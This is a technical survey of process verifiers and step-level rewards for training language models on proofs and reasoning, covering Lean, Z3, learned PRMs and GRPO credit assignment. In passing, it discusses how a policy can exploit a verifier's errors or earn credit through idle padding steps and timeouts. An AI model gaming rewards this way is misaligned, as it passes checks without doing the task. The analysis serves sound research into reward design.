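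Botta and colleagues also consider a form of the knapsack problem in which the solver must choose weights from a list that add up to a given total. Suppose the weights are 3, 5, 8 and 9 and the total is 14. A completability checker rejects the 3 at once, even though the sum is still below 14, because no choice from 5, 8 and 9 adds up to the remaining 11. It then accepts the 5, rejects the 8 and accepts the 9. With a perfect checker, a solver can try every possible next symbol at each position, so it needs at most |Σ|·D checks, where |Σ| is the number of symbols. In this example the solver either takes or leaves each of four weights, so it needs at most eight checks.

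These savings don't include the work inside the checker, which now does the hard part of the computation instead of the generator. The solver does almost nothing except call the checker, so a fast and perfect checker would give a fast solution to the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

Botta and colleagues also trained imperfect checkers, including one for strings of balanced brackets. On 10,000 unusual new prompts, a small language model made about 462 errors under ordinary sampling. When it could erase a few symbols each time the checker rejected its output, it made 200. Errors fell less, from 240 to about 179, when the sampling method already excluded unlikely symbols.

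A completability checker also doesn't preserve the relative probabilities the generator assigns to correct answers. Suppose the generator writes three random bits, at least one of which must be 0. Seven strings qualify, and the generator is equally likely to produce each of them. If the system redraws only rejected bits, the string 110 appears a quarter of the time and each of the others an eighth of the time, because every run that begins with 11 has to end in 0. This doesn't matter if the system needs only one correct proof, but it does if the system needs a fair sample of solutions.

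A completability checker shows only whether a partial solution's value is above zero. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show that knowing the exact value of each partial solution would let a system sample good answers in the right proportions. But they also point out that computing these values is typically intractable, so developers use heuristics or learned estimates.

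### Where stronger checks are affordable

Exact checkers that take little compute usually certify only that a step is well formed or legal, so developers have to find a progress signal elsewhere. The exceptions are tasks whose structure makes a stronger property easy to check.

If the solver can undo every step, a legal step can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. Checking that a move is legal in a sliding-tile puzzle therefore also checks that the puzzle can still be solved, but not whether the move brings the solution closer. Forward deduction has a similar advantage. If every line must follow from the problem and the earlier lines, a useless line doesn't prevent a solution, because later lines don't have to use it.

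A Sudoku checker can give a much stronger guarantee by using deduction, accepting a digit only if every other digit already appears in the cell's row, column or box. Every accepted digit is then part of the solution and leaves fewer cells to fill. But the rule is incomplete, because harder puzzles contain correct digits that it can't justify. During training, a developer can avoid this problem by storing each puzzle's solution and comparing every digit with it. This works because a proper Sudoku has only one solution. In Lean or Sokoban, the same comparison would reject good steps that belong to a different solution.

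Problems that are hard in general can also be manageable at the sizes a developer cares about. If the weights in a knapsack problem are modest whole numbers, a program can tabulate every total that the remaining weights can reach, then check whether the required total is among them. On a 10 × 10 Sokoban board, search is often practical. Baghal tested 50,000 generated puzzles with a solver that considers only pushes and treats two positions as the same if the boxes are in the same places and the player can reach the same area.

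Baghal's solver also uses a fast test that finds some dead ends without a full search. Starting from each goal cell, it pulls an imaginary box backwards and marks every cell the box can reach. The player can never push a box to a goal from an unmarked cell, so the solver discards any push into one. The test never rejects a solvable position, but it misses dead ends in which boxes block each other. Such a partial test is compatible with the hardness theorem, which rules out an efficient critic that has a reasonable chance of catching *every* bad step.

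Lean allows another partial test. *Aristotle* (2025) describes Harmonic's system, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with Lean proofs. For each state with a single goal, the system can also try to prove the goal's negation. If it succeeds, it can abandon the goal as impossible. If it finds neither proof, the test is inconclusive. A learned value function guides the search.

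An ordinary compiler can't usefully check a partial program, because it rejects unfinished code whether or not the code contains a mistake. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) present a way to check partial programs in Rust, a language with strict rules about memory. Their tool closes the open brackets, fills the gaps with placeholders of a suitable type, and passes the result to the standard compiler. For a small Rust-like language, they proved in Lean that the method never rejects a partial program that can still be completed, though it accepts some that can't. In one example from real Rust, it exposes an error four and a half lines before the function is complete.

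In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built a checker for part of TypeScript that accepts a partial program only if it can find a way to complete it. Suppose a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but the function expects text. The checker searches the operations available on numbers and finds that `.toString()` would produce text, so it accepts the line so far. It rejects a continuation that closes the bracket without converting the number.

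Here "completable" means that the program can still satisfy the rules of the type system. In tests on writing and translating code, the method more than halved compilation errors, but the share of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5 to 5.5 per cent in relative terms. A program can satisfy every type rule and still not do what the user asked.

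## Building an exact checker, or learning a substitute

A program can check only the steps it can parse, so whoever builds a checker also decides how the model has to write. A formal language, a typed program or a fixed list of moves gives the checker something definite to test, but each leaves out some reasoning that people do in ordinary language.

### Running the steps through a proof assistant

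In Lean, the builder gets the checker ready-made. The proof below derives a = c from the assumptions a = b and b = c:

```
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a = b) (h2 : b = c) : a = c := by
  rw [h1]
  exact h2
```

Lean first *parses* the line `rw [h1]`, identifying `rw` as the rewriting tactic and `h1` as the rule to rewrite with. Without the square brackets, the line would fail at this step because Lean 4 requires them.

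Next, Lean *elaborates* the tactic, expanding the short command into part of a formal proof. It finds h1 among the assumptions, finds a in the goal and replaces it with b. This leaves the goal b = c and a partial proof with a gap where the proof of b = c will go. The line `rw [h2]` would parse but fail at this stage, because h2 replaces b, and the goal a = c contains no b.

Elaboration checks each tactic, and Lean's kernel applies its stricter check only to the complete proof, once `exact h2` has filled the gap. A tactic with a bug could therefore run without an error and still produce a proof that the kernel rejects.

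*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns these stages into step verdicts. Lean records the state of the proof and any errors as it elaborates. Kim and Yun extract the tactics from the parsed proof, sort them by starting position in the text, and count a tactic as correct if it does not appear in the error log. These steps vary greatly in size. For example, the tactic `have` introduces an intermediate claim and can contain the whole proof of that claim, including many smaller tactics.

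If a tactic runs without an error, proving the goals it leaves is enough to prove the goal it started from, but those goals may be unprovable, as in the `generalize` example. If the proof above stopped after `rw [h1]`, Lean would report an unsolved goal, but the rewriting step would have no error. A checker that uses only the error log also has to ban `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal and produces a warning instead of an error.

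An error from an exact checker doesn't show that the mathematics is wrong. Kim and Yun compare two attempts at an inequality from the 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad, where part of the task is to show that x < 45/8. One model immediately tried `nlinarith`, an automatic tactic for nonlinear inequalities, and it failed. Another model first established some intermediate facts, and `nlinarith` then succeeded. The bound was true all along, but the tactic didn't find a proof without those facts.

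A system that already runs Lean on whole proofs can get a verdict on each tactic with almost no extra computation, because Lean has to elaborate every tactic anyway. Runs can still be slow, and Kim and Yun stopped each one after 15 seconds.

The greater drawback is that the model has to write in Lean. Kim and Yun's models produce Lean code with no explanation in words, and a single call to `nlinarith` can replace an argument that would take a person several lines. A reader then knows that the step is right but not why. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic objection, that language models were not good enough to solve complex problems formally. Harmonic produced Lean proofs of five olympiad problems the same year, so that objection no longer holds for competition mathematics. But Balcan and colleagues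 also point out that it can be hard even to state an informal problem in a formal language, and for a legal argument or a travel plan there may be no agreed formal statement.

### Putting contracts on the parts of a program

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* expresses reasoning as a program instead of free text. The program combines ten kinds of small operation, called *primitives*. One splits a request into tasks, another puts the tasks in order, and another chooses which function to call for each task. A step is one run of a primitive. Each primitive has a type signature, which fixes the kinds of data it takes and returns, and a *contract*, a condition its output must meet.

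The contract for the task-ordering primitive requires the output to contain every task exactly once and to respect all declared dependencies. Ordinary code can check both conditions completely, but a fine-tuned language model supplies the dependencies. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the model omits the refund's dependence on the cancellation. The order "refund, then cancel" passes the contract, even though the airline's system would reject the refund.

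The paper therefore distinguishes two levels of assurance. A *deterministic* contract guarantees its stated property, while an *empirical* contract catches some bad outputs but doesn't prove that the rest are right. Four of the ten primitives are entirely ordinary code, and the other six combine code with a learned model.

Careful design can let deterministic code check more of a model's work. For example, one primitive expands terms in a text using a fixed dictionary. A model decides which terms to expand, and code then confirms that all the original words remain in the same order and that every insertion comes from the dictionary. The model can choose the wrong term, but it can't invent a definition or drop a sentence. Similar code checks text as it enters the program, requiring every text field to be an exact copy of part of the source. A model has to judge whether the program has attributed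 a remark to the right speaker, and no later contract can detect a mistake in that judgment.

These checks take little computation, but the components they test take a lot. The learned models have about 57 billion parameters in total, of which between 3 and 27 billion are active at a time, and the program resends the context to each primitive. The search for a suitable program also needs about 100 examples for each new task. Muse Glimmer 30B averaged 80.6 per cent on a coding benchmark and three kinds of customer-service dialogue, up from 61.4 per cent without the program. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the contracts, because the program also added fine-tuned models and more computation.

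Satisfying type rules is weak evidence of progress. In one experiment, 64 programs drawn at random from those that satisfied the rules had a median accuracy of 17.5 per cent, and only one reached 70 per cent. A search that obeyed the same rules but also compared outputs with the right answers produced a pool of 213 programs with a median of 65.6 per cent. Selection accounts for part of the gap, because the search kept those 213 out of roughly 14,400 candidates.

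The method needs intermediate results that a program can test. For example, a program can check whether a tool call matches a function's signature, but it can't use a contract to judge whether a summary is good, and the paper makes no claim about such tasks.

### Looking steps up in fixed rules

For a small puzzle, the whole checker can be a table. In the river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. He can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage. If each line of the trace states which bank everyone is on, a step is one crossing. There are 16 positions and 40 possible crossings, 20 of which lead from one safe position to another. A table of those 20 crossings is a sound and complete test of legality, and looking up a step takes almost no time.

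Chess has too many positions for a table, so a chess engine works out the legal moves from the current position and looks for the proposed move among them. In logic, a solver can do this work. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, use Z3, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. In their example, the problem supplies three premises, "A implies B", "B implies C" and A, and asks whether C follows. A model answers in two steps:

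1. From "A implies B" and A, conclude B.
2. From B and "A implies B", conclude C.

The checker tests a step by adding the negation of the conclusion to the step's cited premises, then checking whether all of these formulas can be true together. In step 1, the formulas "A implies B", "A" and "not B" can't all be true, so B follows. In step 2, all the formulas are true when A and B are true and C is false, so C doesn't follow from the cited premises and the checker rejects the step. C does follow from the problem as a whole, but the model should have cited "B implies C". The checker also has to confirm that every cited premise comes from the problem or an earlier step, because otherwise a model could assume whatever it needs.

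Checking each step requires one call to the solver and none to a language model. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a solver can be very slow in the worst case, but a single step usually involves only a few formulas.

A fixed format makes steps easy to check, but a model can easily break it. Kamoi and colleagues give the model examples of the format and, if its solution doesn't fit, ask for new ones until one does. The maze checker that Valmeekam and colleagues built rejected many traces for formatting errors alone. The format also excludes guesses, rough estimates and plans, which can help a model find a solution even though no rule could certify them.

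### Training a model on exact labels

Most reasoning that people want checked is in ordinary language. One compromise is to use an exact checker only to label training examples, then train a PRM on them that can handle other kinds of text. Kamoi and colleagues call their version FoVer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote solutions to formal exercises. Z3 labelled 20,000 steps from logic problems, and Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, labelled another 20,000 from proofs about grade-school word problems. In these proofs, the models try to show that a proposed answer follows from the problem's conditions. Half of the labelled steps are wrong.

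The labels require no human annotators. They also require no further calls to a language model, unlike the labels in *Math-Shepherd*. Kamoi and colleagues then fine-tuned the same two language models to read a step and answer "correct" or "incorrect".

They tested these PRMs on reasoning in ordinary language. On ProcessBench they measured how well the scores separate right steps from wrong ones, using a figure called AUROC. It is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen right step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50. They also had each PRM choose the best of seven solutions, scoring each solution by its weakest step. The table compares each model before and after training on the formal labels:

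| Base model | ProcessBench (AUROC) | Best of 7, logic | Best of 7, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 → 77.3 | 48.9% → 50.6% | 53.0% → 54.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.9 → 85.8 | 54.2% → 56.6% | 64.8% → 66.2% |

Both models became much better at recognising wrong steps, although they had trained only on formal steps. They improved only slightly at choosing solutions, and on some benchmarks they got slightly worse. With the Llama model, for example, accuracy on MATH fell from 54.4 to 53.6 per cent. Kamoi and colleagues report that on tasks less like the training data, including general-knowledge questions, the new PRMs did better than the untrained models and about as well as PRMs trained on more expensive labels.

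Even if every label is right, the trained PRM is not an exact checker. Z3 and Isabelle apply rules to formal steps, while the PRM predicts a verdict on an English sentence that neither tool could parse. Its AUROC of 85.8 means that it scores a wrong step above a right one in about one pair out of seven, so a policy can still exploit its mistakes.

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to limit how large the error of such a PRM can be. Leaving out some detail, their bound is

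error on new tasks ≤ training error + Δ + D + 2DL + a term that shrinks with more data

Here Δ is the share of labels that the formal tool gets wrong (the paper calls it "accuracy" but defines it as an error rate). D measures how much the distribution of new steps differs from that of the training steps, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. L measures how sharply the PRM's score can change between similar steps. Perfect labels make Δ zero, but more data can't reduce D. With D = 0.1, the bound allows at least 10 percentage points more error than in training.

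The bound doesn't explain why FoVer works on ordinary language. Isabelle proofs and English sentences hardly overlap, so D is close to 1 and the bound allows any error rate. The experiments don't help much, because the figures are hard to reconcile, with one row giving an error of 0.082 next to an accuracy of 78.6 per cent.

### How many examples a learned checker needs

Suppose nobody can write down the rules, but the right verifier is in a known set H of candidates. In their 2025 paper, Balcan and colleagues use learning theory to work out how many examples a learner needs to find a good verifier.

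In the easiest setting, each example is a trace with its first error marked, or a note that it has none. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the examples. Call a candidate bad if it misjudges at least a fraction ε of traces. It agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so the chance that any bad candidate survives is at most

|H| (1 − ε)^m ≤ |H| e^(−εm)

where |H| is the number of candidates. To bring this chance down to δ, the learner needs at most

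m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. With a million candidates, about 1,700 traces are enough to be 95 per cent sure of an error rate below 1 per cent. With a billion candidates, the number rises only to about 2,400.

For an infinite class of verifiers, the *VC dimension* replaces ln |H|. It is the size of the largest set of cases on which verifiers in the class can produce every possible combination of verdicts. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension and with the logarithm of the maximum trace length.

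This guarantee holds only if future traces come from the same distribution as the training examples. A model that uses the verifier's feedback breaks this condition. When the verifier rejects a step, the model rewrites it, perhaps many times, until a version passes. The rewritten traces come from a different distribution, and repeated attempts are likely to produce a wrong step that the verifier accepts.

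Balcan and colleagues therefore also study a stricter goal, in which the verifier must reject every faulty trace on most problems, regardless of the trace's source. The number of training examples needed depends on how many correct solutions each problem has. If there are only a few and the learner sees them all, it can label every first departure from them as wrong. In that case, the number needed again grows only with ln |H|, or with the VC dimension.

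A verifier of this kind also guides the solver, because it rejects valid steps that don't belong to a known solution. If each problem has a single known solution, a solver can try every possible next step until the verifier accepts one. With 50 possible steps at each point and a solution 20 steps long, this takes at most 1,000 checks. The labels therefore signal progress as well as correctness, as a stored solution does in Sudoku.

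Learning a verifier is harder if a problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees only one of them, picked at random. Suppose a problem's traces fall into 100 equal groups. All the traces in one group are faulty and all the others are correct, but the learner doesn't know which group is faulty. There are 100 candidate verifiers, each rejecting a different group. A correct example rules out only its own group, so after 25 examples at least 75 groups could still be the faulty one. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct traces has to accept some from at least 25 of those remaining groups, so the chance that it accepts faulty traces is at least one in three.

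In such cases, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates. By the same argument, even 250,000 examples are not enough for a million candidates, whereas 1,700 were enough under the easier goal.

This result does not apply to some classes because they are *closed under intersection*, meaning that for any two candidates, the class also contains the verifier that accepts only what both accept. Suppose there are 30 possible axioms and each candidate allows a different subset. There are more than a billion candidates, but the learner can start by allowing nothing and add an axiom whenever a correct trace uses it. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of axioms, not the number of candidates, and it never accepts a trace that uses a forbidden axiom. A developer who can describe the unknown rules as a list of permitted moves is therefore in a much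 better position than one who has to pick a verifier from an arbitrary collection.

### Trading wrong acceptances for wrongful rejections

The 2025 results assume that problems come from a fixed source. Balcan and colleagues drop this assumption in *Verify to Amplify*, which analyses how a verifier learns. Traces arrive one at a time, in any order, and may depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts. After each verdict, the learner finds out whether it made a *soundness mistake* (a wrong acceptance) or a *completeness mistake* (a wrong rejection).

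If accepting a wrong step and rejecting a correct one count as equally bad mistakes, the learner can follow the majority vote of the candidate verifiers that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so a learner that starts with a million makes at most 19 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject any step that a remaining candidate rejects. In the worst case, it makes |H| − 1 mistakes, where |H| is the initial number of candidates.

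Balcan and colleagues explore the ground between these extremes by giving the learner a *soundness budget*, the number of wrong steps it may accept over its lifetime. In the simplest example, exactly one of 1,000 possible steps is wrong. With a budget of zero, the learner has to reject every step not yet confirmed as right, so it may reject all 999 right steps before it knows which one is wrong. With a budget of one, it accepts every step until it accepts the wrong one, and after that single mistake it knows which step to reject.

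A larger example combines this group with another of 30 steps, of which 10 are wrong. The learner knows these numbers but not which steps are wrong. Balcan and colleagues' formula gives the following worst cases for the best possible learner:

| Soundness budget | Most mistakes of both kinds | A strategy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | Reject every step not yet cleared: 20 wrongful rejections in the small group and 999 in the large one |
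| 1 to 10 | 21 | Accept steps in the large group until one proves wrong, and keep rejecting uncleared steps in the small group |
| 11 or more | 11 | Accept every step not yet known to be wrong |

Allowing one wrong acceptance cuts the worst-case total by 998 mistakes. Allowing up to nine more doesn't reduce it further, because the learner can use them up before it has found the last wrong step. A budget of 11 lowers the total by another 10, to 11, but all of those mistakes can be wrong acceptances. If a wrong acceptance does much more harm than a wrongful rejection, a budget of one is clearly the best choice here.

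For any class of a million candidates, the paper's bound on total mistakes is 999,999 with a budget of zero, 1,413 with a budget of one and 181 with a budget of two. Some classes don't need a budget. In the river-crossing puzzle, a learner that doesn't know the rules can begin with an empty list of crossings, reject everything that isn't on the list, and add each crossing that it rejected wrongly. It never accepts an illegal crossing and makes at most 20 mistakes, although the 40 conceivable crossings allow about a trillion sets of rules. But Balcan and colleagues also describe an infinite class for which mistakes have no limit until the budget reaches a certain size.

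The way the learner collects its examples also matters. If a developer trains it on recordings of a model working with a perfect verifier, such as a human expert, the recordings don't show how the model behaves after a wrongful rejection, because a perfect verifier never rejects a right step. Balcan and colleagues construct a model that starts to propose a certain wrong step after a wrongful rejection but almost never proposes it otherwise. A verifier trained on the recordings either rejects a substantial share of right steps or accepts wrong ones at a rate of at least about d/m, where d is the VC dimension and m the number of recordings. Training on the verifier's own interactions with the model lowers the rate of wrong acceptances to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. A fixed collection of labelled steps, however accurate, has the same kind of gap if it contains no traces written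 in response to the verifier's own mistakes.

All these mistake counts measure agreement with a target verifier, so if the target ignores progress, a learner that copies it perfectly will too. Balcan and colleagues note that the framework does not certify progress, which they consider more important for proofs than for checking that a plan contains no unsafe action. The learner can learn about progress only from its labels, for example if the developer labels a partial trace as correct only when it begins one of a few known solutions.

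## Turning step verdicts into a training signal

A checker accepts or rejects each step, but GRPO needs a number for each of the tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. A developer has to decide what number to assign to each verdict and which tokens receive it. A poor choice can train the policy to write steps that are correct but useless.

### From Lean's error log to a reward

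Kim and Yun designed such a scheme for the tactic verdicts that they extract from Lean's error log. Each tactic gets a score:

- 1 if the whole proof succeeds
- −0.05 if the proof fails and the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.1 if the proof fails and the tactic causes the first error or comes after it

They call this treatment of later tactics *first-error propagation*. A language model writes from left to right, so everything after an error continues an invalid proof. Lean also normally stops running a block of tactics at the first error, so later tactics may never reach the log, and without the rule, a system that relied on the log alone would count them as correct. The rule can be too harsh when a proof splits into separate cases, because an error in one case doesn't make the work on the next one wrong.

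The system then subtracts a baseline that depends on how hard the theorem is for the model:

tactic advantage = score − share of the group's proofs that succeed

It adds the result to the first token of the tactic. That token is usually part of the tactic's name, such as `rw` or `apply`, so it largely determines what kind of step follows. Every token in the proof also receives the usual GRPO advantage for the outcome.

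During training, the model writes four proofs of each theorem. Suppose that one succeeds. The outcome rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the successful proof gets an outcome advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The tactics then come out like this:

| Tactic | Score | Tactic advantage | Outcome advantage | Total on first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
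| Any tactic in the successful proof | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +2.48 |
| Before the first error in a failed proof | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.58 | −0.88 |
| At or after the first error | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.93 |

In a failed proof, the faulty tactic's advantage differs by only 0.05 from that of the correct tactics before it. Training makes all of these tactics less likely, and it discourages the correct ones more than GRPO alone, which gives them an advantage of −0.58. The tactic signal mostly repeats the verdict on the whole proof, with extra weight on the tokens that choose a tactic.

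Every tactic in the successful proof scores 1, whether the proof needed it or not. If the proof contains `revert` followed by `intro`, both idle tactics get the same +0.75 as the tactic that closes the goal. Models do write this kind of padding. The failed attempt at the 1960 olympiad inequality that Kim and Yun describe ends with nine copies of `<;> assumption`, which tries to close every goal left by the tactic before it. The tactic before it leaves no goals, so the copies do nothing, but they would have received full credit in a successful proof.

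When all four proofs fail, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but the tactic scores still do. The baseline is zero, so tactics before the first error get −0.05 and the others get −0.10. Training then makes every sampled tactic less likely, with twice the weight on the faulty ones. This can move probability towards tactics that the model hasn't tried, but it gives no positive credit to a correct start. If all four proofs succeed, every score equals the baseline, so neither method provides a training signal.

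Under this scheme, a proof that exceeds the time limit gets zero for both rewards. In a group where every proof fails, zero is the best score available, so training slightly favours proofs that take too long to check over proofs that Lean checks and rejects. Scoring timeouts at −0.1 would remove this preference.

Kim and Yun also describe a failure that better error detection wouldn't fix. The problem is to find all functions f on the whole numbers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Their trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, which failed because the goal concerned an unknown function. The `omega` call received the larger penalty, and the nine substitutions, which were all correct but did not advance the proof, received the smaller one. A useful start would have received the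 same score as those substitutions. To distinguish the two, the system would need a measure of progress, such as a fall in the number of open goals or an estimate of how close the proof is to completion (the idea behind potential-based shaping).

### How much the tactic rewards helped

Kim and Yun trained two models with 7 billion parameters, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 10,000 problems. They tested them on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate ones. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of 64 proofs succeeded, with standard deviations:

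| Training signal | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, MiniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 17.7 ± 0 |
| Outcome only | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.8 | 57.8 ± 1.0 | 17.6 ± 0.3 |
| Both | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 57.8 ± 0.4 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

The combination gained between 0 and 1.3 percentage points over outcome rewards alone, and between 0.8 and 1.4 points with 32 proofs per problem instead of 64. The largest gains amount to about three more of MiniF2F's 244 test problems and two more of ProofNet's 186. The combination never did worse than outcome rewards alone, which suggests a real effect, but the differences are often close to the standard deviations.

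Tactic rewards alone were less reliable and lowered STP-Lean's score on ProofNet. These rewards still depend on the outcome, because a tactic scores 1 only if the whole proof succeeds.

Further experiments with STP-Lean changed one part of the combined method at a time:

| Version | MiniF2F, 32 proofs | MiniF2F, 64 proofs | ProofNet, 32 proofs | ProofNet, 64 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
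| No first-error propagation | 56.4 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 17.4 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| No baseline | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 17.9 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.5 |
| Both penalties −0.1 | 57.7 ± 0.2 | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.6 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
| Penalties −0.05 and −0.5 | 57.0 ± 0.4 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 17.6 ± 0.3 | 18.6 ± 0.8 |
| Credit on all tokens of a tactic | 56.3 ± 0.6 | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
| Credit on the last token | 56.7 ± 0.9 | 57.5 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0 | 17.7 ± 0.5 |
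| Outcome only | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |

The most informative version sets both penalties to −0.1, so a tactic's score depends only on whether the whole proof succeeded, and Lean's verdicts on individual tactics have no effect. This version did about as well as the full method on MiniF2F, so much of the gain there probably comes from the extra weight on first tokens and from having some signal when all four proofs fail. On ProofNet, the full method scored about 1 point higher than this version. That is some evidence that the step verdicts help, but the difference is only about two problems.

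The choice of token seems to matter about as much as the choice of scores. Moving the credit from the first token to the last lowered results by 0.4 to 1.7 points, which Kim and Yun attribute to the first token's role in choosing the tactic. They also tried giving each tactic the sum of its own score and all later ones, which lowered the MiniF2F result with 64 proofs to 57.5. With this sum, a poor step can gain credit from good steps after it.

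The time limit for checking also affected the results. Of the four limits Kim and Yun tried, 5 seconds did worst, because many sound proofs took longer to check and so earned nothing. The best balance came at 15 seconds, and both 10 and 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30. They suspect that a tighter limit favours short, standard proofs, which generalise better.

### Other ways to credit a correct step

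For reasoning in ordinary language, researchers usually use a PRM to find errors. Their rules for turning verdicts into rewards would work equally well with exact verdicts, and several of these rules reduce the penalty for correct steps in failed attempts.

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward the correct start of a failed solution. They found that 88 per cent of 3,000 wrong solutions from training had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct start made up 34 per cent of the steps. Their method treats the first step that the PRM scores below 0.8 as the first error.

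Each token receives a credit of 1 if its attempt reaches the right answer, 0.5 if it belongs to the correct start of a failed attempt, and 0 otherwise. The advantage is this credit minus the group's average, which weights every attempt equally. Suppose again that one of four attempts succeeds, and that the correct start fills a third of each failed attempt. The failed attempts then average 0.17, and the group averages 0.375. Tokens in the successful attempt get +0.63, those in the correct starts get +0.13, and the remaining tokens of the failed attempts get −0.38. If all four attempts fail, the correct starts get +0.33 and the remaining tokens get −0.17, so training can reinforce a correct start before the model has solved the problem.

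The correct start still gets a negative advantage when the model usually succeeds, such as −0.29 with three successes and one failure. For a stronger model that had already learned to follow instructions, Liu and colleagues found that raising any negative advantage on the correct start to zero worked better.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, their method raised average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested, from 33.7 to 35.4 per cent, from 36.6 to 38.0 and from 42.9 to 44.8. A simpler method, which combines the average step score and the outcome into one reward for the whole response, did worse than GRPO for all three.

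In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues asked a model to continue from the correct opening steps of its own failed solutions. Of 30 competition questions, the model solved 8 at least once this way after failing all 32 tries from scratch. The comparison favors the method because the model got another 32 tries from each opening, or up to about a thousand extra tries per question.

They also prove a result about an idealised tree of reasoning steps with H levels and few correct paths. A learner with outcome rewards needs at least about 2^H/H samples, while one rewarded for correct partial paths needs only about H. With 20 levels, that is roughly 52,000 samples against 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Jia and colleagues' theorem rules out such an exponential gap only when the data already cover the steps the new policy will take, whereas here the learner has to find the rare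 correct paths itself. This reduction also requires correct steps to lead towards an answer. If the tree had long branches of correct steps that made no progress, the same rewards would lead the learner down them.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when outcome rewards provide no training signal. It trains with ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and switches to the PRM's step scores when every answer is wrong. Groups with no right answers are common. After one pass through the training data, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still failed every attempt on 39.9 per cent of MATH problems and 78.2 per cent of problems from the harder DAPO-MATH dataset.

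Within a failed group, each step receives the sum of its own score and all later scores in that response. The method then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. For example, take two failed responses of three steps, and score an accepted step 1 and a rejected one 0:

| Response | Verdicts | Sums | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | accept, accept, reject | 2, 1, 0 | +1.79, +0.45, −0.89 |
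| B | accept, reject, reject | 1, 0, 0 | +0.45, −0.89, −0.89 |

The opening step of response A gets the most credit because a correct step follows it. But it would also get more credit if ten idle steps followed it, since an exact checker would accept all ten. Agrawal and colleagues prove that their advantages don't change if the policy shifts or rescales all the sums for a problem in the same way. The proof doesn't cover padding a single response, which changes that response's sums relative to the others.

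They report average gains over GRPO of about 20 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model, but these are averages of the relative gains on six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 24.8 to 27.8 per cent for the smaller model and from 42.0 to 43.6 per cent for the larger one. One benchmark, AMC, accounts for about two thirds of the smaller model's gain.

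Choosing when to use the step scores mattered more than choosing how to distribute them. Without the restriction to failed groups, the smaller model averaged 21.7 per cent, below ordinary GRPO. A cruder method, which multiplies the PRM's step scores into one reward for the whole response, averaged 10.0 per cent without the restriction and 26.7 per cent with it. An exact checker wouldn't make the PRM's mistakes, but the restriction could still help, because it keeps step scores from rewarding idle steps on any problem that the model sometimes solves.

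*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) keeps the advantage for the whole response but sets it to zero on any step where it conflicts with the PRM's verdict. Only accepted steps keep the positive advantage of a successful response, and only rejected steps keep the negative advantage of a failed one. Training with this *selective advantage* gave an average score of 44.0 per cent on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1 per cent when the reward was the PRM's verdict on the whole solution and 38 per cent when it came from an answer key. In Lean, a successful proof contains no rejected steps, so the rule would change only failed proofs, where it would stop correct tactics from being penalised.

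The next table applies these rules to a group of four attempts, one of which succeeds. It assumes that step verdicts are perfect and that the first error comes a third of the way through each failed attempt. The rules use different scales, so the signs of the values are more meaningful than their sizes.

| Rule | Any step of the success | Correct start of a failure | First wrong step | If all four fail |
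|---|---|---|---|---|
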